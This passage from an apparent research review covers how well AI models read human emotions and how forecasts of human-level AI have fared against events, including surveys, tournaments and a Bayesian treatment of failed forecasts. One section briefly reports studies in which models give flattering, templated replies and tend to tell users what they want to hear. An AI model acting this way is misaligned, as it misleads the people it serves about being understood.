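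The models agreed with the authors better than either group of judges did, but their score was only 0.40 out of 1. When the models named an emotion, the author had marked it 38% of the time on average, the same as for the judges who resembled the author. The models' advantage was that they found half of the emotions the authors had marked, while those judges found 29%. The authors marked the emotions they thought a post expressed, so this test is still easier than identifying what they felt.

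The monologues that El-Tawil's team used are a stricter test because the speakers rated their own feelings immediately after talking. The team also gave transcripts to gpt-oss-20B, a general language model that they hadn't trained to recognise emotions. It judged how positive or negative the speakers felt about as well as human observers did, but neither the model nor the observers could tell how calm or excited the speakers felt.

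| Material | Measure of agreement with the person | Models | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | Score for 28 labels (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.32 if similar to the author, 0.28 if not |
| Spoken monologues | Negative to positive feeling (1 is perfect) | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Spoken monologues | Calm to excited feeling (1 is perfect) | 0.04 | −0.18 |
| Conversations with a chatbot | Score for exact mood words (0 to 1) | 0.11 to 0.14 | Not measured |

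*Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) found a better result for models, using personal stories that people had told on video. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini received only transcripts, but they inferred the storytellers' emotions at least as accurately as 127 students, some of whom had read the transcripts while others had watched the videos. Students who saw the storytellers' faces and heard their voices had no advantage over the models, so here too much of the useful information seems to have been in the words.

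The last row of the table comes from *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026). Eleven people had 200 conversations with chatbots and tagged moments when their mood changed, using a standard list of 20 mood words. Lubrano and colleagues then had eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predict the tags from the conversations.

The very low scores understate the models' ability. "Nervous" and "jittery" counted as different answers, and tagging was optional, so a model could lose marks for correctly naming a feeling that the person hadn't recorded. But partial credit for similar words only raised the scores to between 0.23 and 0.28. Ten of the eleven models scored nearly the same on exact words, although they differed considerably in general ability. If this pattern continues, more capable models won't necessarily be much better at reading an individual's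 mood from text, perhaps because people leave so much out of what they type.

Models are better at predicting an average person's feelings than a particular person's. *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* (Suominen, 2026) compared GPT-4's ratings of emotional videos and images with those of 519 people, who rated how the material made them feel. GPT-4's ratings predicted people's typical reactions well. Like Cowen's averaged facial expressions, such predictions could help a film-maker test a scene, but they would be much less useful for a device meant to read its owner's feelings.

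### Could the test scores be misleading?

The models' training data may have included published test questions, which would let a model score well from memorised answers. The full STEU and STEM questions are available online. Schlegel and colleagues report two results that make memorisation less likely to be the whole explanation. Questions that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models (a correlation of 0.46), a pattern that wouldn't appear if the models were relying only on memorised answers. The models' average score was also highest on the GECo Regulation test, whose questions are under copyright, though they may still have been in the training data.

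The researchers also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. Volunteers judged that 88% of the 105 new scenarios were not very similar to any original, and people found the new tests about as hard overall as the originals. This is evidence that ChatGPT-4 could do more than copy, but weaker evidence about how it solved the original tests. The new tests varied a lot in quality. People scored 93% on the new STEM, compared with 69% on the short form of the original, and 47% on the new GEMOK-Blends, compared with 68%.

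Li's study is better protected against this problem. Some of the posts might have been in a model's training data, but the labels weren't, because the authors supplied them for the study. The models still did better than the human judges, so memorised answers can't explain all their success.

Multiple choice is another possible weakness, since a model can rule out silly answers without knowing the right one. An open-ended test avoids this by asking people to describe in their own words how characters would feel. According to *Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, even the early ChatGPT-3.5 did better on such a test than a French sample of 750 people, and two psychologists judged that its answers fitted the situations. However, the test gives more points for subtle and varied descriptions of emotion, which language models produce easily. Oded's study answers the multiple-choice objection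 better, because the models had to interpret long, messy stories from real people.

Culture is a bigger problem. The five tests came from Australia and Switzerland, and Schlegel and colleagues warn that the answers scored as correct may be wrong in other cultures. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found that models represent emotions in similar ways across five languages. But the models could just as easily be applying one culture's assumptions to all five. In the study by Lv and colleagues, all nine models did better in Chinese than in English, the opposite of what we would expect from a simple Western bias. The team was Chinese, though, so its questions and official answers may have suited Chinese ways of expressing emotion.

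Models can also be biased within a single country. In AttuneBench, where all the participants were American, the models' average score with partial credit was 0.31 for people without a mental health diagnosis and 0.20 for those with one. Only five of the eleven participants reported a diagnosis, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it appeared for every model. An app that offers emotional support might therefore be least accurate for some of the people most likely to need it. Li and colleagues found that telling models an author's age, gender and race improved their labels only slightly.

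Finally, people may mistake a flattering reply for an understanding one. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), people rated replies to 101 Reddit posts by users seeking support. Three language models averaged between 4.1 and 4.2 for empathy, compared with 3.7 for human writers with a background in psychology. But the models' replies tended to follow a template. A sympathetic template can please almost anyone, so high ratings are poor evidence that a model has understood the person.

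Lv and colleagues found that a model's skill at identifying emotions often doesn't match its skill at responding to them in conversation. GPT-5 had one of the best scores on the fixed-answer questions but came last of nine in Chinese conversation and eighth in English, partly because it tended to give a brief acknowledgement and then a list of solutions. Kimi-k2, which was much worse at identifying emotions, came first in English and second in Chinese. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that a model's internal emotion patterns affect how readily it tells users what they want to hear.

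Flattery can't explain a right answer on a fixed test or a match with an author's own label, so this objection applies mainly to ratings of replies. Models also have trouble predicting what will please a particular person. In AttuneBench, models predicted which of two replies the user would prefer, and the best was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five of the eleven models tended to rank the replies in the wrong order.

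### Verdicts at the end of 2026

Machines have done better at naming expressions than at reading feelings in the other two senses. They can match human raters on posed faces and some kinds of speech, but they still have difficulty with subtle emotions and comparisons between videos.

Language models can also respond appropriately to emotions, at least in a single written reply, since readers often prefer a model's reply to a person's. The evidence is weaker for long conversations, where people may tire of formulaic replies and a good reply depends more on what the particular person wants.

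Inferring what people feel is still unreliable. Given the same words, language models do this about as well as human strangers, and sometimes better, but strangers aren't very good at it.

None of the dated forecasts about emotion qualifies as met by another route, mostly because language models came too late:

- The Japanese plan for computers with human-like emotional capabilities had a deadline of about 2017, when no program came close.
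- El Kaliouby's emotion chip was due in 2020. Language models were then little known to the public, and they didn't respond to a frown.
- Gartner's forecast about families had a deadline at the end of 2022. ChatGPT came out a month earlier, but it knew only what users typed into it, and most people had never used it.
- Gartner's forecast about advertising was due in 2024. By then chatbots were popular, but the large platforms still didn't choose most advertisements by emotion.

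All four forecasts therefore still count as misses. The forecast of an AI chip in Japan's surveys is still too vague to score, even though programs running on ordinary chips can now do much of what its description suggests.

A text-only tutor only partly fulfils Picard's hope of a teaching program that notices a pupil's frustration. A pupil can now type "I've tried this four times and I hate it" and get a patient explanation, but the tutor won't notice a pupil who silently gives up.

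Gartner's forecast comparing machines with families could still come true, but late. Lubrano and colleagues cite a survey in which about 13% of American adolescents and young adults had asked a language model for mental health advice, so some users have probably told chatbots about worries that their families don't know about. But more information may not be enough. When Lubrano and colleagues gave the models each person's psychological profile and their mood before the conversation, most models' overall scores didn't improve. None of these studies compared a model's judgement of a person's feelings with a relative's judgement of the same person.

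## Have experts on human-level AI usually been too early or too late?

Language models arrived too late to meet the forecasts about emotion, but they learned to do many other things sooner than AI researchers had expected. In contrast, every forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed was too early. This is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, because until human-level AI exists, nobody can show that a date such as 2060 was too late.

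### What the pioneers promised

Herbert Simon made the most famous early forecasts on 14 November 1957, at a banquet in Pittsburgh for specialists in operations research, the use of mathematics to run factories and other organisations. He wrote the speech with his colleague Allen Newell. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) argued that computers had so far handled problems with a numerical goal and a known method, while most of an executive's problems have neither. They said programs were starting to tackle these vaguer problems with rules of thumb. They had helped to write one that found proofs of theorems, another program played decent checkers, and a computer in Illinois composed music. They warned that there were still very few such examples.

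Simon then made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them, and they come first in the table below.

| Forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion (Simon, 1957) | 1967 | Missed |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem (Simon, 1957) | 1967 | Missed |
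| A computer writes music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value (Simon, 1957) | 1967 | Too vague to score |
| Most theories in psychology are computer programs or statements about them (Simon, 1957) | 1967 | Missed |
| Machines design better machines and take over science (Good, 1962) | 1978 | Missed |
| Machines can do any work a man can do (Simon, 1960 and 1965) | 1985 | Missed |
| The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" (Minsky, 1967) | About 1997 | Missed |
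| Computers reach adult human intelligence (median answer in Michie's poll, 1972) | 2022 | Missed |

The chess forecast took 40 years to come true instead of ten. A program settled a 60-year-old problem in algebra in 1996, though mathematicians could argue about how important the problem was. The music forecast is hard to score. In 1962 Iannis Xenakis had an IBM computer work out a piece from rules he had written, and people can reasonably disagree about whether he or the computer composed it.

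Simon published the claim about "any work that a man can do" in 1960 and again in a 1965 book, so its latest possible deadline was 1985. He also said people would keep many jobs, but only because of cost, so this caveat doesn't make his claim about machines' abilities more accurate. His list of jobs that would stay human, which included manual work in rough surroundings and services that depend on meeting face to face, has proved more accurate.

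In 1961, Marvin Minsky said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime, but the word "may" means the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong. In 1967 he wrote, without that hedge, that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines. The deadline was 1997 if a generation is 30 years and 2007 if it is 40, so the forecast was too early either way.

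The 1970 *Life* article with Minsky's disputed forecast of three to eight years is unreliable. Muehlhauser found that it calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a Stanford robot as fit to explore the Moon alone for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who had helped the reporter said many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky later recalled agreeing with John McCarthy that an intelligent machine would take between four and 400 years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky saying so dates from 1981, so nobody can be sure what he believed in 1970.

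I. J. Good revised his forecast several times between 1959 and 1970, and his expected date moved about 15 years later. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he named 1978, in 1965 he thought a machine far beyond any human intellect was more likely than not by 2000, and in 1970 he gave a date of about 1994.

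### How general was the optimism?

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and traced famous predictions to their original sources to see whether the field had repeatedly promised human-level AI. He concluded that some of the founders did expect it within a couple of decades. One reason was that many of them believed a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, and that the rest would follow. They also expected to find out fairly soon how people think.

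But he places the peak of this optimism between 1956 and 1973 and thinks later writers have exaggerated it. Some people were cautious even then. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider passed on an Air Force study group's estimate that machines wouldn't do much militarily useful thinking alone until 1980. Until machines could, people and computers would have to work together, which Licklider said might last ten years or 500.

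The 1972 poll that the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported is the best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought. About a third of those polled expected adult human intelligence in 20 to 50 years. Some expected it sooner, and a larger group expected it later. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* counts 63 answers and puts the median at 50 years. That figure is crude, since the questionnaire seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years. Still, only two of the ten later surveys that AI Impacts compared it with had a longer median. The 50 years ended in 2022 without machines reaching that level, so the most pessimistic group in Michie's poll was right.

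After about 1973, hardly any expert put a date on human-level AI. The boom of the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job, such as checking orders for computers. The standard collection of forecasts has only three made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec, and all three were based on trends in computer power. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, where they warned each other about raising expectations too high. Over a period of about 15 years, a few prominent people had promised human-level AI, and their colleagues remembered the embarrassment. The popular story that the field makes the same promise every decade is therefore wrong.

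The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case against them in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for RAND. He argued that people don't think by following explicit rules, so programs built from such rules would soon stop improving. Muehlhauser expected the report to be a confused attack but was impressed by it. He judged that Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons, and that AI researchers had barely answered him.

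Dreyfus was much less reliable about particular tasks. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed in the style of the time, and many of those statements, taken literally, are now false. He made fun of a chess program that had lost to a ten-year-old, and two years later he lost to a program at MIT. He thought that good players zero in on promising moves instead of counting through the possibilities, and that computers couldn't zero in this way. He may well have been right about people, but a machine can do a task without doing it the human way. Deep Blue won by counting through far more possibilities than any person could.

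### Are experts any better than amateurs?

A few famous names can't show whether expertise helps. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong boiled each of these down to a single year:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
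- If the source collected several experts' opinions, he took the median expert's.
- If the forecaster dated only a weaker AI or a superhuman one, he used that date without adjusting it.

He also had to decide what people meant by phrases such as "during this century", so another reader might have got somewhat different dates.

Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by journalists, writers and other amateurs. The experts also disagreed with each other, often by 50 years or more. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that both groups probably reached their dates through similar habits of thought. This didn't surprise them, because people become good at judgements when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody gets such feedback about a machine that has never existed.

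The data did not support the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The joke that AI is always 20 years away fits the data a little better, but about two-thirds of the experts predicted a different wait.

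Armstrong and Sotala's bleakest finding was that 15 failed predictions looked much like the rest, which suggested that the newer ones would fail too. AI Impacts rejects this inference because the predictions that have failed by any given date are bound to be mostly short-range ones. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three dates predicted in 1980 have passed without AI, as have two of those predicted in 1990 and one of those predicted in 2000. Half of the failed predictions are ten-year ones, although only a third of all the predictions were. If the failures still look like the whole collection, the older predictions must have differed from the newer ones.

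AI Impacts then compared old and new predictions. All six from before 1980 predicted a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Predictions from before and after 2000 were very similar. This could mean that forecasters ignored what had happened in the meantime, but it could also be reasonable. Someone who thinks AI has the same small chance of arriving each year should expect the same wait in 2010 as in 1990, just as ten failed rolls of a die don't shorten the expected wait for a six.

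### Surveys with milestones that people can check

Surveys of AI researchers since 2016 provide some of the missing feedback because they also ask about smaller tasks. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. For each event, respondents gave three estimates, such as the years by which they thought it was 10%, 50% and 90% likely to happen. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The forecast date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

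In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers similar questions (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. The table compares some forecasts from both surveys with what happened.

| Task for AI | Survey | Even odds by | Achieved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
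| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | 2019 | Met, 1 year early |
| Write simple programs in Python, such as a sorting routine | 2016 | 2024 | 2021 | Met, 3 years early |
| Write a school history essay that gets high grades | 2016 | 2026 | 2023 | Met, 3 years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 | Met, 25 years early |
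| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2016 | 2059 | 2026 | Met for difficulty, 33 years early |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2023 | 2045 | 2026 | Met for difficulty, 19 years early |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 | Met, 24 years early |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2023 | 2028 | By 2026 | Met |
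| Beat the best players at the video game *Angry Birds* | 2016 | 2019 | Not by 2023 | Missed |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Not by 2023 | Missed |

A forecast that is 30 years too late still counts as "met", so the label doesn't show how large these errors were. The mathematics forecasts were the furthest off. In November 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam, where the best human score was 90. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts the hypothesis among hundreds of long-standing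 problems that mathematicians and AI have solved since September.

The milestone about theorems also requires the machine to routinely choose and prove them by itself. Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude and pointed it towards a promising approach. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Claude then made advances that went beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics. The proof is clearly hard enough for any journal, but Claude didn't produce it by itself.

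The *Angry Birds* forecast may not have been too optimistic. The question was about what a leading laboratory could do if it tried, and few have had much reason to try. Laundry is a better example of over-optimism, because many companies want to sell a household robot.

Scott Alexander graded the 2016 survey in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023, when most of these results were still to come. He found that six milestones had arrived earlier than forecast and six later, and was amazed by how accurate the experts had been. He was particularly struck that they had predicted 2023 for the school essay. But the published paper gives 2026, so he graded the experts a little generously.

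He judged the summer 2022 repeat of the survey much more harshly. Three judges decided that ChatGPT, released about three months later, had achieved five of the milestones. The researchers had expected those to take four, five, five, nine and ten years. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done, putting the poker milestone in 2027 although a program had beaten a World Series champion in 2019. The order in which they expected AI to achieve tasks had almost no relation to the actual order (a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match).

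The same surveys also asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical work, which is a stricter threshold than human-level AI. The 2016 survey gave 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey from late 2019 with a slightly looser definition, gave 2060, as did the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, with ChatGPT in wide use, the date was 2047. None of these dates has arrived yet.

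### What prizes and practice added

Forecasting tournaments ought to do better than surveys, because entrants take time over their answers and often have a record to protect. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters, people with excellent results in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on various risks. They worked in teams for four months, with prizes for accuracy and good explanations. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities participants had assigned to four results that later happened.

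| Result | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of school contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts did better here, though neither group did well. The same people were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines to be capturing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and their individual members did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Many of the questions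 were about things that change slowly, which favored the formula somewhat.

Forecasters' views on human-level AI depended heavily on the question. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. To qualify, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and learn an old Atari game. But in a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that AI could cheaply replace human labour by 2070. Part of that gap is reasonable, since replacing all labour is harder than passing four tests. But some superforecasters also contradicted themselves in the follow-up. About 38% agreed that AI of this general kind would arise within 50 years, while only 26% gave it even odds by 2070.

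Forecasts for a single year have been much more accurate. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, predicted the best scores AI would reach by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
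| Fixing real faults in software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% to 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% to 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Security contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three leading AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

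Some starting scores rose while the survey was open, when OpenAI announced a stronger model. Half of these forecasters expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, yet they were too optimistic only about software. Those who expected this to happen after 2030 did about as well as the rest at predicting the next year's scores, so accuracy on those scores is weak evidence of who is right about human-level AI.

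Forecasts could be off by years even when made just before the event. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the proof, forecasters expected it in 2035. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict, because solving it would depend on an insight nobody had yet had.

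### Why the errors point both ways

Part of the contrast comes from comparing different people. The pioneers were too early about individual tasks, as Simon's chess forecast shows, as well as about the whole goal. The researchers who were too late about mathematics also gave dates for the whole goal, but those have not yet been tested. Lists of achievements also tend to make forecasts look too late, while lists of failures make them look too early. If researchers expected a task to be achieved in 2050, the only error that could have shown up by now is that their date was too late. This bias can't explain the tournament results, because the forecasters gave probabilities for a fixed date and could have erred either way.

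Both kinds of error could have come from the same mistaken assumption, that whatever is hard for a clever person must need general intelligence. The founders thought this about chess, so they expected a chess champion to arrive along with much of the rest of human thought. The researchers of 2016 seem to have thought it about mathematics. They expected AI to fold laundry by 2022, but to prove publishable theorems only in 2059, two years before it could do everything better than people. In both cases, machines acquired the skill without general intelligence.

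Habit probably matters too. Alexander suggests that people pick a distance that sounds right, perhaps five years for a moderately hard task and 30 or more for a very hard one, and give the same answer whatever the year. Such a person will be too early when progress is slow and too late when it is fast. If forecasters had worked purely by habit, their dates would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. If they had held firm views, the dates would not have moved. The median shift was three years, so habit seems to account for about half of how they chose dates. But it can't explain the sudden jump from 2060 to 2047, when researchers evidently responded to what they saw.

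Researchers' answers also changed with the wording of the questions, which is more evidence that many were improvised. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers asked for the year when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while those asked for its probability by fixed years put it 34 years away. The date also moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task. In 2016, researchers expected their own job to be automated later than the date by which they thought machines would do every task better than people, which is impossible.

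Mathematics also helps explain why someone can be too cautious about each ability but too bold about human-level AI, which arrives only when the last necessary ability does. Suppose it needs 20 independent abilities, each with a 95% chance of being ready by some date. The chance that all 20 are ready is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A forecaster who looks at the typical ability will feel almost certain that human-level AI will arrive by then, even though the odds are against it. In practice, progress in one ability usually helps others, which raises the figure, but a single slow ability can still delay human-level AI.

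Most of the abilities that AI gained earlier than forecast are ones where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. A program can try millions of proofs or pieces of code, and its developers can train it on the ones that work. They can't check a year of good management that way. The slow arrival of household robots also fits this pattern, though robots have to practise in the real world as well. School essays fit less well, because they have no answer key and AI still learned to write them earlier than forecast.

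Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers the possibility that AI will keep solving the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. If so, the surveys' dates for human-level AI could still be too early, even though their dates for individual abilities were far too late. But mathematical skill might also help AI speed up AI research, in which case the dates for human-level AI would be too late as well.

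## How should this record change belief in a present-day timeline?

Every forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed was wrong, yet people keep making new ones, with dates from 2027 to 2050. The old failures are a good reason to give a confident date little weight, but they are not a reason to believe that the new forecasts will fail too.

### What failed forecasts are evidence of

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing a belief in response to evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

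odds after hearing the forecast = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often people make confident ten-year forecasts when human-level AI is within ten years, divided by how often they make them when it isn't. Someone who starts with a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years has odds of 1 to 9. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Share who make the forecast when AI is near | Share who make it when AI is far off | Likelihood ratio | Chance after hearing it |
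|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| 30% | 30% | 1 | 10% |
| 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 5% |

In the middle row, the forecast is equally likely to be made whether or not it is correct, so it isn't evidence for or against what it predicts. The right response is to ignore it and keep the 10%.

A forecast is evidence against its own prediction only in the bottom row, where people promise AI more often when it is far off. The field's history shows little sign of this. The pioneers were most optimistic between 1956 and 1973, while programs were gaining new abilities, and hardly any experts gave dates in the leaner years that followed.

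A record of failed forecasts shows how often researchers predict human-level AI when it is far off, which is only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The numerator is unknown because nobody has yet seen what forecasters say in the last decade before human-level AI. In Michie's 1972 poll, 27% of researchers wrongly expected it within twenty years. Even if every researcher would give that answer when human-level AI was near, the answer would be only 1 ÷ 0.27, or 3.7, times as likely as when it was far off. Such a forecast could therefore raise a 10% chance that human-level AI is near to 29% at most.

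The true ratio is probably lower, because experts also fail to notice when an advance is near. So a shortage of confident forecasts doesn't show that an advance is far off.

A forecast of an early date is better evidence when it comes from someone who rarely makes one. If only 5% of such people would forecast an early date when it was wrong, the likelihood ratio could be as high as 20. But we can multiply the ratios for several forecasts only if the forecasters reached their dates independently. Forecasts from ten people who have all read the same report provide little more evidence than a forecast from one of them.

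Sceptics' records need the same care. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, someone who says 0% every year has a better record than someone who correctly says 2%. Similarly, anyone since 1956 who has said that human-level AI would not arrive that decade has been right so far, whether or not they understood the subject.

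### The choice of comparison decides the answer

A more direct method is to count how often similar forecasts came true. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession turns such a count into a probability. If *k* of *n* past cases succeeded, the chance that the next one will is

(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely before we look at any cases. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a short run of failures never gives a probability of exactly zero.

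The difficulty is deciding which cases are similar. These counts are illustrative, but they roughly match how brain projects and forecasts of measured tasks have turned out.

| Reference class | Successes | Cases | Chance that the next one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large projects to copy or imitate the brain | 0 | 6 | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| Forecasts of tasks that someone can measure | 9 | 12 | 10/14 = 71% |
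| Both together | 9 | 18 | 10/20 = 50% |

The same forecast of human-level AI gets 12.5% or 71% depending only on which row we put it in. Pooling the rows gives 50%, but this avoids deciding which row fits the forecast.

Small counts also make these estimates very uncertain. Under the rule's own assumptions, the success rate has a 90% chance of lying between about 1% and 35% for the first class, and between about 50% and 89% for the second. The 12.5% depends heavily on the imaginary success the rule adds. Adding half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure instead of one of each is equally defensible, and it lowers the 12.5% to 7% but hardly changes the 71%. The rule also treats the cases as independent, which they often aren't. Markram's forecasts for 2019 and 2023, for example, relied on much the same method, so they are closer to one failure than two.

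Another option is to ignore forecasts and count years. Researchers have worked on AI for about 70 years without reaching human level. If every year had the same unknown chance of success, the same reasoning gives a probability of *m* ÷ (70 + *m* + 1) that human-level AI arrives in the next *m* years. That is 5% by the end of 2030 and 25% by the end of 2050.

This is a useful starting point because it doesn't depend on anybody's promises. But it gives 1975, when a few hundred people worked with feeble computers, the same weight as 2026. Someone who measures effort by money or computing power would find that most of it has come in the last few years, and would expect more from the next few.

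### Is human-level AI a brain project or a measured task?

Human-level AI, like the brain projects, has a single distant goal. A machine that can do most but not all mental work hasn't reached it, just as a brain simulation without learning hasn't reached its own. Researchers also disagree about what counts as reaching it, and may not know everything that is missing. Sempere thinks that in AI, the true explanation may be one that nobody is considering, and points out that observers generally failed to foresee language models.

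But AI developers don't depend on discoveries about the brain, and they can test their systems every day. Most of the abilities they have been adding arrived earlier than forecasters predicted. If human-level AI is just the last in a long series of such abilities, the brain projects are the wrong comparison.

Part of this disagreement is about AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that current AI is best at this kind of work, because a developer can see whether a change makes training more efficient. If so, AI research belongs with the measured tasks, and a machine that does it would develop whatever was still missing. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that models will become superhuman engineers within a few years, but he expects this to make experiments easier without dramatically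 changing the nature of the models.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses a third reference class by grouping AI with electricity and the internet. That class is good for estimating how quickly a technology changes the world, but it is little help in predicting when researchers will invent something.

The best row to start from depends on the forecast's threshold. Writing software faster than a team of engineers is a measured task, so the 71% row is a fair place to start. Matching people in every occupation is closer to the brain projects, because one ability that proves hard to achieve can delay it. Many timelines forecast the first kind of AI and then assume the second will follow soon after, but the two steps need separate probabilities.

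### Five questions to put to a timeline

The earlier cases suggest what to ask of any date:

1. What must the machine do, and who decides whether it has? RAND's panel got an earlier date by replacing "the most significant intelligence on earth" with a machine that passes IQ tests.
2. What measured trend supports the date, and does the trend lead to the goal? Moravec was right about the price of computing, but cheap computing didn't bring human-level AI with it.
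3. Does the date depend on one route? Kurzweil expected brain scans to supply the software, and the scans never became good enough.
4. What does the forecaster gain? A ten-year promise helped Markram's project win its funding, and el Kaliouby was selling the technology she predicted.
5. What should be visible within a year or two? Payne's plan to map ten times as much mouse brain each year can fail long before its final date. The promise of a simulated human brain had no such early test.

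Each weak answer brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1, although a forecaster with something to gain may still be right, and a single route may work.

### The expert panel's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the current forecast date with the most exact threshold. To qualify, an AI on sale to customers must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also can't cost more than five times as much as a person.

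The wording is flawed, though, because the institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such an AI existed, rather than when it would exist. A panellist who thought the others would be slow to admit it should give a later date. The institute had already revised one report because of an error involving a question about what panellists would think, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel. A footnote to the new results also describes a stricter threshold, top human performance.

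The median expert gave an 80% chance of reaching the threshold before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% to remove that assumption gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians don't multiply exactly. Counting years, which uses no information about AI, gives 25% and 15% for the same dates, so the panel is only moderately more optimistic.

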